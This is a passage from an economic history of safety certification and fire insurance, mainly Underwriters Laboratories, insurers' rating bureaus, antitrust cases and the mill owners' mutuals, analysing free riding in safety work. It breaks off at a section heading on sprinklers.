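# Private certification, insurance and free riding in safety standards for high-risk technologies

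## Why safety standards invite free riding, and what certifiers and insurers can change

A safety standard specifies in writing how a product, a building or a plant must perform so that it does not injure people or destroy property. Governments write some of these standards and private bodies write many others. Certification means attesting that something conforms to a standard, and it is usually called third-party certification when neither the maker nor the buyer does the attesting. A product that passes may carry a certification mark, a legally protected sign that it has passed a named body's tests, such as the UL mark of Underwriters Laboratories found on electrical goods. The practice is widespread. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) cites a 2001 US government directory that lists 180 private American organisations certifying more than 850 types of product, from adhesives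 to yachts.

Insurers pay for fires and injuries, so they have reason to want fewer of them. Some write safety codes, inspect their customers' premises and fund research. Lawyers and economists have long disputed how often this leaves people safer than they would be without insurance.

Certifiers and insurers both have to deal with free riding, which means benefiting from safety work that others pay for. Safety work is especially vulnerable to it because test results are expensive to obtain but cost almost nothing to copy.

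### Public goods and club goods

A public good is, roughly, one that everybody in a group can enjoy if anybody can. Definitions vary, as the Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Public Goods* (2001) explains, but two features matter most for safety work. One person's use leaves no less for others, and keeping outsiders from using the good costs too much. If a laboratory publishes its finding that a certain wire covering catches fire at a certain temperature, a thousand makers can use it as easily as one, and the laboratory that paid for the experiment cannot stop them. Standards share these features. Tassey (1999), in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, describes them as a form of technical infrastructure with considerable public good content.

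Firms usually spend too little on safety because their rivals share the benefits. Research into safer designs helps rivals who can copy them. Writing a standard takes months of engineers' time, and the standard does the most good when everyone reads it, but that also makes it hardest to charge for. Competition can reduce spending further even when nobody copies, because each firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of testing. If a test programme costs 100 and one firm sells a thousand units, the programme adds 0.1 to the cost of each unit. If ten firms split those sales equally and each runs its own tests, it adds 1. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), a survey by an employee of a company that underwrites AI risks, finds that this argument has strong theoretical support but that the evidence is unsettled. One study of pollution control found more spending in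 concentrated industries, but later work contradicted it.

Suppose ten makers could share a single programme that costs 100, and each would gain 15 from the results. Their combined gain would be 150, so the programme is worth having. A maker that paid for it alone would lose 85. If all ten shared the bill, each would pay 10 and come out 5 ahead, but each would do better still if the other nine paid. Because every maker reasons this way, the programme never starts.

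A certification mark changes this calculation because the makers can agree that only those who pay may display it. If buyers want the mark, a maker that stays out loses the benefit of displaying it. The table shows one maker's position when the other nine pay.

| The maker's choice | Results open to all | Mark reserved for payers |
|---|---|---|
| Pays its tenth of the cost | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
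| Pays nothing | 15 | 0 |

Economists call the arrangement in the right-hand column a club good, which many people can use at once but whose members can exclude those who do not pay. James Buchanan wrote the founding paper on clubs. *Retrospectives*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, recounts that his broader aim was to show how people could each pay exactly what they wished towards a shared good, without an outside observer trying to work out their preferences.

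The table assumes that makers get the whole gain of 15 only with the mark, but some of it usually reaches non-members through the published findings. If 6 of the 15 does, the mark is worth only 9 to a maker that must pay 10 for it, so the maker stays out. With these numbers, the club survives only while non-members get less than 5. The club is also hard to start. The programme costs 100 however many makers join, so six members would each pay nearly 17 for a benefit of 15, and membership pays for itself only once a seventh has joined. Somebody has to cover the loss until then. Somebody also has to make buyers want the mark, because makers lose nothing by going without it if no shopper or insurer asks for it.

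### Four free-rider problems

The easiest kind of free riding to address is makers using standards that others paid for, and a certification mark is best suited to this case. A mark alone does less about three other kinds of free riding that hinder safety work.

A careless manufacturer can benefit from its industry's good reputation. Buyers often know that toasters in general are safe without knowing much about any particular toaster, so a maker that skimps on insulation owes some of its sales to its rivals' care. If its toasters cause house fires, its rivals' reputations suffer too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people must contribute resources from cases where they must refrain from something harmful, such as polluting. Helping to fund a laboratory is a case of the first kind, but protecting a shared reputation depends mostly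 on restraint, which requires inspections because collecting fees does not ensure it. A certification mark helps buyers tell careful firms from careless ones if they look for it, but it helps less after a disaster that frightens people away from the whole industry, including certified firms. Trout also reports that reputation disciplines firms less as their number grows.

Owners of buildings create a third problem, because fires spread. A householder who fits sprinklers also protects the house next door but cannot charge the neighbour for it, so he counts only part of the benefit when deciding whether to buy them. The neighbour can neglect his own precautions and still get some protection from those sprinklers. Car theft creates a similar problem. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, condensed from a 2012 law review article by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, gives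 the example of LoJack, a transmitter that helps owners recover stolen cars. LoJack deters theft generally, including of cars without it, so owners buy too few. An insurer that covers many cars does gain from the general fall in theft, so insurers give substantial discounts, often 20 percent, to owners who install one.

A fire insurer that covered every house in the street would also capture the benefits to neighbours. Usually it covers only some of the houses, which creates the fourth problem: insurers gain from a rival's spending on prevention. Suppose an insurer with a tenth of the market spends 100 on fire research that prevents 400 of losses across the industry. Only 40 of those losses would have fallen on its own policies, so it is 60 worse off, while its competitors, who spent nothing, are 360 better off.

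If the insurers fund the research jointly, each in proportion to its market share, the same firm pays 10 and still saves 40, while the industry spends 100 and saves 400. But an insurer that refuses to join also saves 40 and pays nothing, so joint funding needs a way to make members pay. Withholding the benefit from non-subscribers, which works for makers, does not work for insurers, because an insurer that did not subscribe still benefits once builders adopt safer wiring. Firm size also matters, since an insurer with more than a quarter of the market in this example would profit from funding all the research itself. Trout cites empirical work in which monopoly insurers invested more in reducing losses.

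An insurer can also lose the benefit of its safety work when a client leaves, and joint research does not prevent this. The insurer may spend months teaching a factory owner to store solvents properly, and the following year a competitor may offer the now safer factory a lower premium. The owner might even decide that the factory is safe enough to go without insurance. A law that makes insurance compulsory stops the owner from dropping it, but not from switching to the competitor.

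### What an insurer can do, and moral hazard

The standard economic objection to relying on insurers is moral hazard, the loss of care that follows when someone else bears the cost of an accident. For example, suppose a house worth 100,000 has an unswept chimney and a one in a hundred chance of burning down this year. Sweeping the chimney costs 100 and halves the chance, so an uninsured owner who pays for it cuts his expected loss by 500. If he has full insurance at a fixed price, sweeping saves him no money, though he may still do it out of fear for his life.

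An insurer can restore the owner's incentive to have the chimney swept in several ways. It can offer a discount of 300 to an owner who produces the sweep's receipt, which leaves the owner and the insurer each 200 better off. It can make the owner bear part of any loss, but even if he must pay the first 10,000 of the damage, sweeping saves him an expected 50, which is less than the sweep costs. It can send an inspector, make an annual sweep a condition of cover, or decline to insure houses with old chimneys. After a fire, it can investigate and refuse to pay an owner who lied about the sweep. The Cato Institute article defends this last practice as cheap verification, because the insurer need only check the applications of the few customers who make a claim, and the prospect of being caught keeps the others honest. The article also acknowledges the risk that an insurer will ask vague questions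 on purpose to have an excuse later.

Pricing has an advantage over a rule that requires sprinklers in every house, because an insurer can offer a discount that reflects the reduction in risk and let the owners who can install sprinklers cheaply do so. Insurers may also know more than their customers about which precautions matter. An owner knows whether he has swept his chimney, but an insurer with thousands of claims on file has a better idea of how much sweeping reduces the risk, and can advise him. Insurers can also fund research into safer chimneys, but this raises the free-riding problem again, because their rivals would share the gain.

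Insurers sell protection against risk, but they also profit from reducing it. Once a customer has paid the year's premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss that is avoided. Lower losses also allow lower premiums, which attract customers.

In the chimney example, though, the insurer's discounts and inspections only offset the carelessness that insurance caused, since an uninsured owner would have called the sweep anyway. Much of what insurers do about risk is of this kind. To make people safer than they would be without insurance, an insurer has to get them to take precautions they would neglect if uninsured. Trout argues that this is possible only where something already distorts the incentive to take care. The four free-rider problems are such distortions, and two others matter for dangerous technologies.

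### Harm to outsiders and firms that cannot pay

Third-party harm is harm to people who neither made nor bought the product, such as a family whose well is poisoned by solvent from a nearby dry cleaner. The market gives sellers some reason to protect their customers, because people pay more for goods they believe to be safe and avoid those with a bad record. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have argued that this can partly or even wholly replace legal liability as a reason for care. Their argument is weaker where buyers cannot judge the danger, and it does not cover the family, who have no purchase to withhold. The dry cleaner's customers have no particular reason to complain, so the family depends on the law to make the dry cleaner pay. Trout therefore expects insurers to matter more for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers. Moral hazard is usually worse for harm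 to outsiders too, because the dry cleaner is not exposed to the poisoned water, whereas the chimney owner fears for his own life.

Legal liability also deters too little when a person is judgment-proof, meaning that his assets fall far short of the harm he may cause. For example, a driver with savings of 2,000 and worn brakes might have a one in a thousand chance this year of causing injuries worth 200,000. New brakes would cost 50 and remove the danger, sparing the people he might hit an expected loss of 200. But the driver can lose at most his 2,000, so new brakes would save him an expected 2, and he keeps the old ones.

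Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that would have to pay the full 200,000 will charge about 200 a year for a car with worn brakes and very little for one with good brakes, so the driver now saves money by fitting good brakes. He has no more wealth than before, but he now pays for the risk every year through the premium, instead of facing an unlikely loss that he could escape. This works only if the insurer can find out about the brakes. The law also has to require the cover, because nobody would choose to pay 200 to remove a risk that costs him 2.

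Companies are in the driver's position whenever an accident could cost more than everything they own. For a large company, this applies only to tail risk, a very small chance of a very large loss. Trout cites some evidence of the problem from studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's work on drilling, which found that compulsory insurance helped. In theory, a firm close to bankruptcy may instead spend freely on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. Shavell argues that this effect is small when the accident is very unlikely, which is the case that matters most here.

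Insurers can also cut their costs without making anyone safer. A liability insurer pays for harm that a court attributes to its customer, so it can save money by preventing accidents or by making fault harder to prove, for instance by having lawyers keep records of negligence hidden. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further and argue that insurers may shift losses onto customers and victims, or even keep long-term risks alive, because without risk there is no demand for cover. Other scholars dispute that insurers do this deliberately. The incentive to contest claims instead of reducing hazards is harder to dismiss, and Trout, who favours regulation by insurance, considers it the worst way the approach can fail. He proposes clearer and stricter liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about.

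Certifiers have a corresponding weakness, because the fees that sustain their testing usually come from the firms whose products they test, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. A firm that dislikes a strict certifier can look for a lenient one. Lytton warns that competition among certifiers sometimes leads them to lower their standards, both to cut the cost of their services and to ask less of their clients. If anyone can buy a mark, careless makers can free ride on the reputation that stricter testing earned. Someone with money at stake needs to notice, and an insurer that relied on the mark to price its policies is an obvious candidate, because it pays when a certified product burns. An assessment of any private safety scheme, whether for electrical goods or nuclear plants, should therefore establish who paid for the work, who was shut out for not paying, and who lost money when the certifier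 was wrong.

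## Underwriters Laboratories and electrical fires

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in 1894 as a single room above a Chicago fire station and became the best-known tester of electrical goods in the United States. Fire insurers funded it until about 1917, when manufacturers took over. Its founder, William Henry Merrill, had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when few people in the electrical trade had laboratory training. He then inspected wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of local fire insurers, and urged it to test new electrical equipment before the public could buy it, but the Board refused.

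Merrill got a second chance in Chicago, which was preparing for the World's Columbian Exposition of 1893. The fair's builders had strung untried wiring close to plaster and jute. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, recounts that fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought Merrill from Boston to inspect the installations, and they issued the policies partly because of his work. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair ran without a major electrical fire, while Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) describes fires from lamps and wiring as commonplace. Both accounts may be right if the fires were small.

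Merrill stayed on and opened his laboratory with about $350 worth of equipment. Its first funders were two insurers' associations, the Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union, according to UL Standards & Engagement, one of the non-profits descended from the laboratory. The first report, dated 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that the paper would not burn but did soak up water, which made it a poor insulator. In 1895 he and his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

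The cost was low enough for two associations to bear, even though insurers outside Chicago could use the findings for free. Duplicate testing was a more pressing problem. The crude generators used to produce acetylene, a newly discovered lighting gas, tended to explode, and insurers in Boston and Atlanta began testing them as well. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) describes how the separate efforts produced conflicting reports until the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the national association of shareholder-owned fire insurers, concentrated the work in Chicago. The Board had already begun giving the laboratory a small allowance, and in 1903 it voted a larger sum, which paid for a fireproof building. Funding the laboratory through a national association removed much of the free riding among insurers, because most of the companies that benefited from the research now contributed to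 it.

Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* dates the first list of approved fittings and devices to 1898. Underwriters Laboratories incorporated in Illinois in 1901, under a charter that allowed it to contract with manufacturers about recommending their appliances "to insurance organizations". Its first standard, published in 1903, covered tin-clad fire doors and was still in force when UL Standards & Engagement's *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* appeared in 2023.

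By most accounts, UL began its label service in 1906, inspecting factories and issuing labels for individual products, though Merrill said in 1914 that the service was nine years old. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* connects the service with a fire that killed 602 people in December 1903. Staff at the theatre had tried to put out the flames with an extinguisher made of ten cents' worth of baking soda in a five-cent tube. Merrill was apparently struck by how easily anyone could sell such things.

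### From sample to label

A manufacturer that wanted a listing applied to UL with a description of the device, and UL replied with the number and sizes of samples to send. The manufacturer paid for the tests whether or not the product passed. In 1916, the tests took a month on average, and about half of the products submitted passed. Each result applied only to the product UL had examined, which dealt with the simplest kind of free riding. A rival could learn from the published standard, but it could not use another manufacturer's test result and had to pay for its own tests to get a listing.

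The engineers tested for misuse as well as normal use. When a maker sent in a hot-air hand dryer for washrooms, they tied down its foot switch, as if somebody had left a bucket on it, and dropped marbles into the nozzle, as a mischievous boy might. They stalled motors with the current on and cut off the water to electric water heaters. Brearley also quotes their report on a toaster designed to sell for ten cents, which was in flames within six minutes when they placed it on a bare pine board with a square of asbestos where the bread would go.

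After a product passed the tests, the engineers' findings went to a council of outside experts, many from insurance companies, who could reject them. An engineer then visited the factory to check that it could make the product in quantity to the same design. UL released labels only after a local inspector had examined the first batch against a handbook written for that product. Inspectors kept returning, sometimes without warning, and the maker could not change the design, even to improve it, without consulting UL.

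Merrill thought these later visits mattered more than the original test. In a 1914 speech to fire-protection specialists, reprinted in Schulte (2012), *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, he called it a fallacy to judge a factory's whole output by one sample. By then 60 percent of UL's work was done outside its laboratories, and its inspectors worked at about 1,000 factories. Without these inspections, a maker could have won the label with a carefully built sample, then lowered its standards while still benefiting from the reputation that more honest makers had given the label. UL also tested samples bought from shops or taken out of buildings, and compared the number of faults found in different products over periods of up to several years.

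Brearley describes a manufacturer who made labelled products at twelve plants and thought UL's inspections were unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter. UL's inspectors found that some of the plants ignored his instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. Fixing these problems took three years. UL owned the copyright in Brearley's book and Merrill wrote its introduction, so its anecdotes all flatter the laboratory, but this one is plausible because a head office has trouble seeing what its plants do. An outside inspector whose employer can withhold the labels has the access and authority to find out.

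UL also charged for its labels. The Free Market's *What Keeps Us Safe?* (1996) describes a tiny fee for every mark that a company put on a product, on top of a testing fee of between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. A fee per label rises with sales, so small makers are not driven away by having to pay as much as large ones. If the fee were one cent, a firm that sold 10,000 sockets would pay $100 and one that sold a million would pay $10,000. UL issued about 30 million labels in 1912, 40 million in 1913 and 50 million in 1915, and by 1922 it was issuing 50 million a month.

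### Who asked for the label

Makers put up with all this only because their customers wanted the label. Brearley describes a 1922 auction in Brooklyn where the auctioneer assured about fifty electrical dealers that a case of receptacles was approved, and the lot sold for ten dollars a hundred. When the buyer found that the receptacles were not on UL's list, the auctioneer had to put them up again, and the best bid was four dollars. A witness said that most of those present were the cheapest kind of dealer. They presumably cared less about fires than about what they could resell, which depended on what insurers and building inspectors demanded.

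Insurers created demand for acceptable electrical fittings through the price of fire cover. In most American cities, they jointly supported a rating bureau that surveyed commercial buildings and published a rate for each. Its schedule began with a basic rate for a sound building in that town, added a charge for each defect and deducted something for each protection. Suppose a shop owner has 20,000 of cover at a basic rate of 1 per 100, and so pays 200 a year. If the bureau adds 0.2 per 100 for substandard wiring, he pays 240. If acceptable fittings cost 100 more than the cheap ones, he recovers the difference in two and a half years and then saves 40 a year.

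Schedule rating required a quick way to tell good equipment from bad. A surveyor walking through a shop could see whether a fire door hung properly, but he could not judge the rubber inside a cable. UL's chemists tested the rubber, using a procedure that would have filled more than ten pages of Brearley's book. A surveyor who saw the label did not have to repeat their work. The label therefore made schedule rating cheaper to run, and schedule rating gave owners a reason to ask for labelled goods.

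City inspectors also created demand for listings. The National Electrical Code, a set of model rules for installing wiring, first appeared in 1897, after insurers, electrical firms and engineers agreed to merge several competing codes. The National Fire Protection Association, a membership body for people concerned with fire safety, has sponsored it since 1911. A 1914 agreement divided the work among the Association, UL and the National Board, and gave UL alone the job of judging whether a device was suitable. Cities and states adopt the Code as law, and their electrical inspectors then have to decide whether the equipment in a building is acceptable. Most inspectors have no laboratory, so they look for a listing.

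By 1988, law, insurance and certification reinforced one another. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the US Supreme Court observed that many governments adopted the National Electrical Code with little or no change, that many insurers refused to cover buildings that departed from it, and that laboratories such as UL would not normally list a product the Code did not allow. A manufacturer could legally sell an unlisted switch in many places but still have trouble finding an electrician willing to install it.

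The pressure was weaker on goods that nobody inspected. A city official may check a switch that an electrician installs, but nobody checks an iron that a householder buys and plugs in. Wernick writes that an electric iron introduced in 1912 became very popular even though early models frequently started fires, and that UL did not list a flat iron until 1926. People therefore bought large numbers of irons without the label for about fourteen years, which suggests that a certification mark alone does not keep dangerous goods off the market. Department stores and other large retailers later demanded listed appliances, partly because they feared lawsuits.

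### Joint rates and antitrust law

Insurers had reasons to set rates together, although competition should in principle have made each of them charge for bad wiring. If bad wiring added 40 a year to the expected losses on a shop, an insurer that waived the charge would lose 40 a year on average. But a single company saw too few fires to know whether the right charge was 40 or 10. Surveying every building was expensive, and a rival could copy the resulting rate without sending its own inspectors. Agents earned commission on the policies they sold, so they had reason to place a shop with whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. A company short of cash might also take the premium now and hope to avoid a citywide fire.

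A rating bureau dealt with these problems by pooling loss records and spreading the cost of surveys over all its members. It could also account for the danger one building posed to the next, because its members together insured most of the buildings on a street.

But the same arrangement let insurers fix prices, because a bureau that set an extra charge for bad wiring could also set a high basic rate for everybody. Several states passed laws against such agreements from the 1880s onwards, while others, including New York after a legislative inquiry in 1910 and 1911, permitted rating bureaus and supervised them. Federal antitrust law did not apply, since the Supreme Court had held in 1869 that insurance was not interstate commerce.

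The Supreme Court reversed its earlier position in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), ruling by four votes to three that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce and that the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing, applied to it. The government had charged an association of nearly 200 fire insurers with fixing rates in six southern states, where its members sold about 90 percent of the fire insurance written by shareholder-owned companies. According to the indictment, the association enforced its rates by denying reinsurance to nonmembers, punishing independent agents who represented them and threatening their customers with boycotts.

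Congress responded within a year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which applies federal antitrust law to the business of insurance only where states do not regulate it, though agreements to boycott, coerce or intimidate remain illegal. The states quickly passed laws that let rating bureaus continue under official supervision. Most of the bureaus later merged into one organisation, the Insurance Services Office, which since about 1990 has published estimates of expected losses and left each insurer to add its own expenses and profit.

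This settlement kept the parts of joint rating most useful for safety, the shared loss data and surveys, so nobody can say with confidence how the label would have fared if the bureaus had disappeared in 1944. Many cities already had electrical codes in force by then, so demand for listed goods would probably have survived, though it might not have thirty or forty years earlier.

### From insurers' money to makers' fees

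The National Board stopped contributing to Underwriters Laboratories (UL) long before the antitrust case. UL dates the financial separation to 1917, while Wernick's chronology dates it to 1916, when manufacturers' fees first covered the laboratory's costs. In 1955, Popular Electronics still described the Board as UL's sponsor but added that manufacturers' payments financed all of the work.

Both sides had reasons to separate. C. F. Shallcross of the National Board worried that disputes over UL's decisions would drag the Board into court, and cited a controversy over wire and lawsuits over fire hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill objected to press notices suggesting that the Board still made large annual contributions. He warned that the notices would not hold up against UL's published accounts and would eventually backfire on whoever issued them.

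In the same correspondence Merrill praised the insurers for having contributed a quarter of a million dollars, the price of getting the club started, which took a little over twenty years. The sum was small compared with the country's fire losses, which Alvah Small, a UL vice-president, put at nearly $500 million for 1921, about two thousand times as much. Even so, a testing company that depended on fees from the outset would have struggled to raise the money, because in 1894 no manufacturer had reason to pay for a label that no buyer had heard of. The insurers were willing to pay because they wanted the test results for their own use.

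From about 1917, manufacturers paid UL to certify their products, but several features of the arrangement limited UL's incentive to please them.

UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, so a rejection did not immediately reduce its income. It had thousands of clients and would lose little if any one manufacturer left, whereas credit-rating agencies depended far more on a few large customers. Manufacturers also had few alternatives for decades, because surveyors and city inspectors asked for UL's label by name. UL was a non-profit organisation, a status the Internal Revenue Service confirmed in 1954, so it had no shareholders to press for easier standards and more business.

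After insurers stopped funding UL, they continued to sit on the councils that reviewed its engineers' findings. By the early 1920s, the Electrical Council alone had 48 members. A. G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. The insurers' companies would have to pay for fires if UL approved bad equipment. Their involvement was probably the most valuable protection because it put those who stood to lose from lax testing in a position to stop it, and it cost the National Board very little.

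UL also policed how companies described its certifications. Securitron Magnalock, which makes electric locks, told its sales representatives in the 1990s that a new lock was "UL approved", although UL had only recognised it as a component. The Free Market, a newsletter of the libertarian Mises Institute, reports that UL suspended the listing and made the company correct the claim with all its employees. Brearley tells a similar story about bribery, in which a manufacturer whose device had finally passed gave each of four engineers a watch worth a thousand dollars. They handed the watches to Merrill, who returned them after an hour of heated argument in his office.

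Accounts differ on how much UL helped its clients. Its authorised history records that the engineers took pride in not acting as consultants on failed products. In 1923, Brearley praised them for giving manufacturers expert criticism before the formal tests and attributed the success of hundreds of products partly to this advice. Such advice makes products safer, but engineers who have helped design a product may find it harder to reject.

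Critics have doubted that the safeguards were enough. The Free Market, a newsletter that admires UL as an alternative to government, quotes the trial lawyers' representative Stuart Statler calling it "totally driven by industry money" and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader dismissing its standards as the lowest common denominator. In the mid-1990s UL was also in dispute with federal officials over its listing of a two-dollar connector for joining copper to aluminium wire. The Free Market argues that the connector was a sensible compromise for householders who could not afford to rewire, but reports no test results that would settle the matter.

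### Competing laboratories and a listed company

Manufacturers can now choose among laboratories. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified electrical equipment, and its early rules named only UL and Factory Mutual, the testing arm of a group of insurers owned by their policyholders. MET Laboratories, a smaller rival in Baltimore, challenged the rules in court. In 1988 OSHA removed the two names and let any qualified laboratory apply for recognition. Around twenty laboratories are now recognized, each with its own mark. OSHA audits them and requires them to be independent of the firms whose products they test, to inspect factories and to control the use of their marks.

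Competition between laboratories lowers prices and shortens delays, but it removes one of the safeguards of UL's strictness, because a manufacturer that fails at one laboratory can try another. OSHA limits this problem by requiring all of them to test to recognised standards. They therefore cannot compete by writing easier standards, although they can still differ in how thoroughly they test. OSHA has thus taken over part of the job that insurers once did on UL's councils, but unlike the insurers, it does not pay for fire losses.

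Recognition also revived a form of free riding. UL writes many of the standards that its competitors use, so it bears the cost of drafting them while other laboratories earn fees from applying them. UL's present structure is one way to pay for the drafting. UL moved its commercial testing into a company in 2012 and now consists of three bodies. Two are non-profits, UL Research Institutes, which studies hazards, and UL Standards & Engagement, which writes the standards. The third, UL Solutions, tests and certifies products and has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024.

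When UL Solutions went public, UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares on offer, received the proceeds, and kept control through shares with extra votes. Profits from certification can therefore fund standards that competitors use freely. But UL Solutions now has outside shareholders who want growth, and its controlling owner, which writes the standards, also benefits when the company sells more tests. For a century, UL told the public that it worked for service, not profit. The new arrangement is too recent to show whether the UL mark's credibility depended on that promise.

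### What the fire figures can show

The National Fire Protection Association attributed more than 30,000 home fires a year in the United States to wiring, lighting and related equipment in the late 2010s. Americans now use far more electricity in far more buildings than they did in 1894, so the risk from each socket or appliance has almost certainly fallen a long way, though how much of that fall is due to UL is a separate question.

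The early figures are little help in judging whether testing reduced electrical fires. According to UL (2019), members of the National Board were dismayed in 1922 that total fire losses were still rising after nearly thirty years of testing and a great deal of public education. Those losses included fires from every cause, and the country was building rapidly, so they would have risen with property values even if each building had become safer. Counts of electrical fires alone are even less reliable. Brearley mentions that people used to blame fires of unknown origin on defective insulation and had largely stopped doing so by 1923. Better investigation could therefore explain a fall in recorded electrical fires over those years as much as better wire could.

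UL's effect on electrical fires is hard to separate from that of other improvements made in the same decades. As UL's label spread, cities adopted the Electrical Code, which governs how electricians install wiring. Manufacturers learned from experience, circuit breakers replaced fuses that householders could bypass with a coin, and fire brigades improved. Comparing the fire records of labelled and unlabelled products would not show how much the label itself helped, because careful manufacturers were probably more willing to submit their goods. A better study would compare similar cities that began requiring listed equipment at different times, but it would need consistent records of fire causes going back to the early twentieth century.

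There is clearer evidence that UL changed what firms sold. Half of the products submitted in 1916 failed, and makers often changed their designs to pass. In an early test of automatic sprinklers, Merrill and his colleague William Robinson criticised several models then in standard use, and the manufacturers began making the improvements the reports indicated. Brearley's claim that UL saved thousands of lives each year may be true, but he gives no calculation.

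Certification also protects people only from hazards the tests cover. UL's work in its early decades helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, as its authorised history acknowledges. Asbestos resisted fire very well, but nobody was testing what its fibres did to the lungs of the people who mined, installed and removed it.

### Cheated tests and a packed vote

Federal Pacific Electric sold circuit breakers that went into millions of American homes between the 1950s and the 1980s. A breaker is supposed to cut off the current when a circuit carries too much, before the wires overheat. Reliance Electric bought the company in 1979 and disclosed the following year that Federal Pacific had for years used deceptive and improper practices to obtain UL listings for many of its breakers, which carried UL's mark throughout that time.

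The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, investigated Federal Pacific's circuit breakers, many of which are still in use, and closed its inquiry in 1983. Some of the breakers had failed UL's tests, but the Commission said that it lacked the data to establish a serious risk of injury, and that collecting the data would cost several million dollars of its $34 million annual budget. In a later class action, a New Jersey court found that Federal Pacific had committed consumer fraud by knowingly selling breakers that it had not tested to UL's standards, although the label indicated that it had.

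An obvious weakness of UL's system was that much of the follow-up testing took place in the manufacturer's own factory, with its staff and equipment. This gave a dishonest firm opportunities to cheat that it would not have had in UL's laboratory. UL would have had a better chance of discovering the fraud if it had bought breakers from shops and tested them independently, as it had done with wire in the 1920s. Insurers did not discover the fraud either, although they were paying for house fires. A breaker that fails to trip does no harm until something else goes wrong. By then the fire may have destroyed the evidence, and an investigator is likely to blame the overloaded wire. A new owner discovered the fraud while inspecting the company it had just bought.

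The dispute over plastic conduit in *Allied Tube* shows a different weakness. Conduit is the tubing that protects electric wires in a building, and in 1980 most of it was steel. Indian Head, which made a plastic version, asked the National Fire Protection Association to permit its use in the 1981 edition of the Electrical Code. A professional panel agreed, and the proposal then needed only a simple majority at the association's annual meeting. Steel producers had a legitimate concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a fire, but they did not rely on that argument to win the vote.

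Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, joined other steel interests in recruiting 230 people to become members of the association and vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

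A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost sales, tripled under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict seven to two in 1988. Companies are generally free to lobby a legislature together, even for selfish reasons. Allied argued that the same protection should apply because so many governments copied the Code into law, but the Court refused to treat a private association, whose members included firms with money at stake, as a legislature.

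The steel interests had spent a little over $100,000 on memberships and travel. That was enough because fewer than 800 of the association's more than 30,000 members voted. Everybody who uses a building benefits from a sound electrical code, but hardly any will pay to attend the meeting, and this free riding leaves the decision to firms with sales to protect. Plastic conduit entered the Code in 1984 for buildings of less than three storeys and in 1987 for all buildings.

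## Fire insurers that kept the gains from prevention

The shareholder-owned fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories shared the cost of testing equipment, but each could still lose the customers it had made safer. Mill owners in New England largely avoided this problem by insuring one another, and nineteen Swiss cantons did so by giving a public insurer a monopoly. Both kinds of insurer spent heavily on prevention and reported low losses. It is hard to tell how much prevention contributed, because an insurer can also achieve low losses by covering only buildings that were already unlikely to burn.

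### The mill owners' mutuals

Zachariah Allen equipped his Rhode Island textile mill with fire doors, sprinklers and other safeguards that few mills had at the time. According to the Hagley Museum and Library, insurance rates were rising for every mill regardless of its record, and Allen's insurer refused to charge him less. In 1835 he and other owners who had taken similar precautions set up the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company in Providence. Its policyholders owned the company, which offered lower premiums to mills it judged to be at low risk.

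Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, describes how the Boston Manufacturers Mutual worked. Mill owners founded the company in 1850, and Atkinson had led it since 1878. Each member paid a deposit at the start of the term. The company paid losses and expenses from the deposits and returned the rest as dividends. If losses exceeded the deposits, the members had to make up the difference, and for many years each signed notes promising up to five times his cash premium. None of the associated mutuals had called for this extra money since 1850.

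The mill owners who paid for safeguards received the savings when those safeguards prevented fires. A shareholder-owned company had trouble attracting them because its premiums had to cover agents' commissions and profit, while the senior mutuals employed no agents and solicited no business.

The mutuals also had little reason to compete with one another over prevention. In the early years each would risk no more than $15,000 or $30,000 on a single mill, so a large mill needed policies from several of them. The Boston company customarily took two parts of the risk and the other senior companies one part each, so an improvement at one mill saved money for all of them in fixed proportions. In 1878 they also began to share the cost of inspections. They still could not cover the largest mills in full. Baranoff explains in a history of American fire insurance that the mutuals placed the excess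 with shareholder-owned companies, whose fixed capital let them cover larger amounts.

Owning the insurer does little by itself to reduce moral hazard. The Boston company began with 110 members, and if they had shared losses equally, a member whose neglect caused a $30,000 fire would have lost only about $270 through smaller dividends. The mutuals relied on inspection and the threat of expulsion to keep members careful. Atkinson's officers judged a mill's managers as well as its buildings, and told the few members who claimed too much after a fire that they could not stay. Atkinson knew of no case in fifty years in which an owner had set fire to his own mill for the money. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers reducing risk involve mutuals, and attributes this partly to peer pressure and members' knowledge of one another's business.

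### Sprinklers and the loss record

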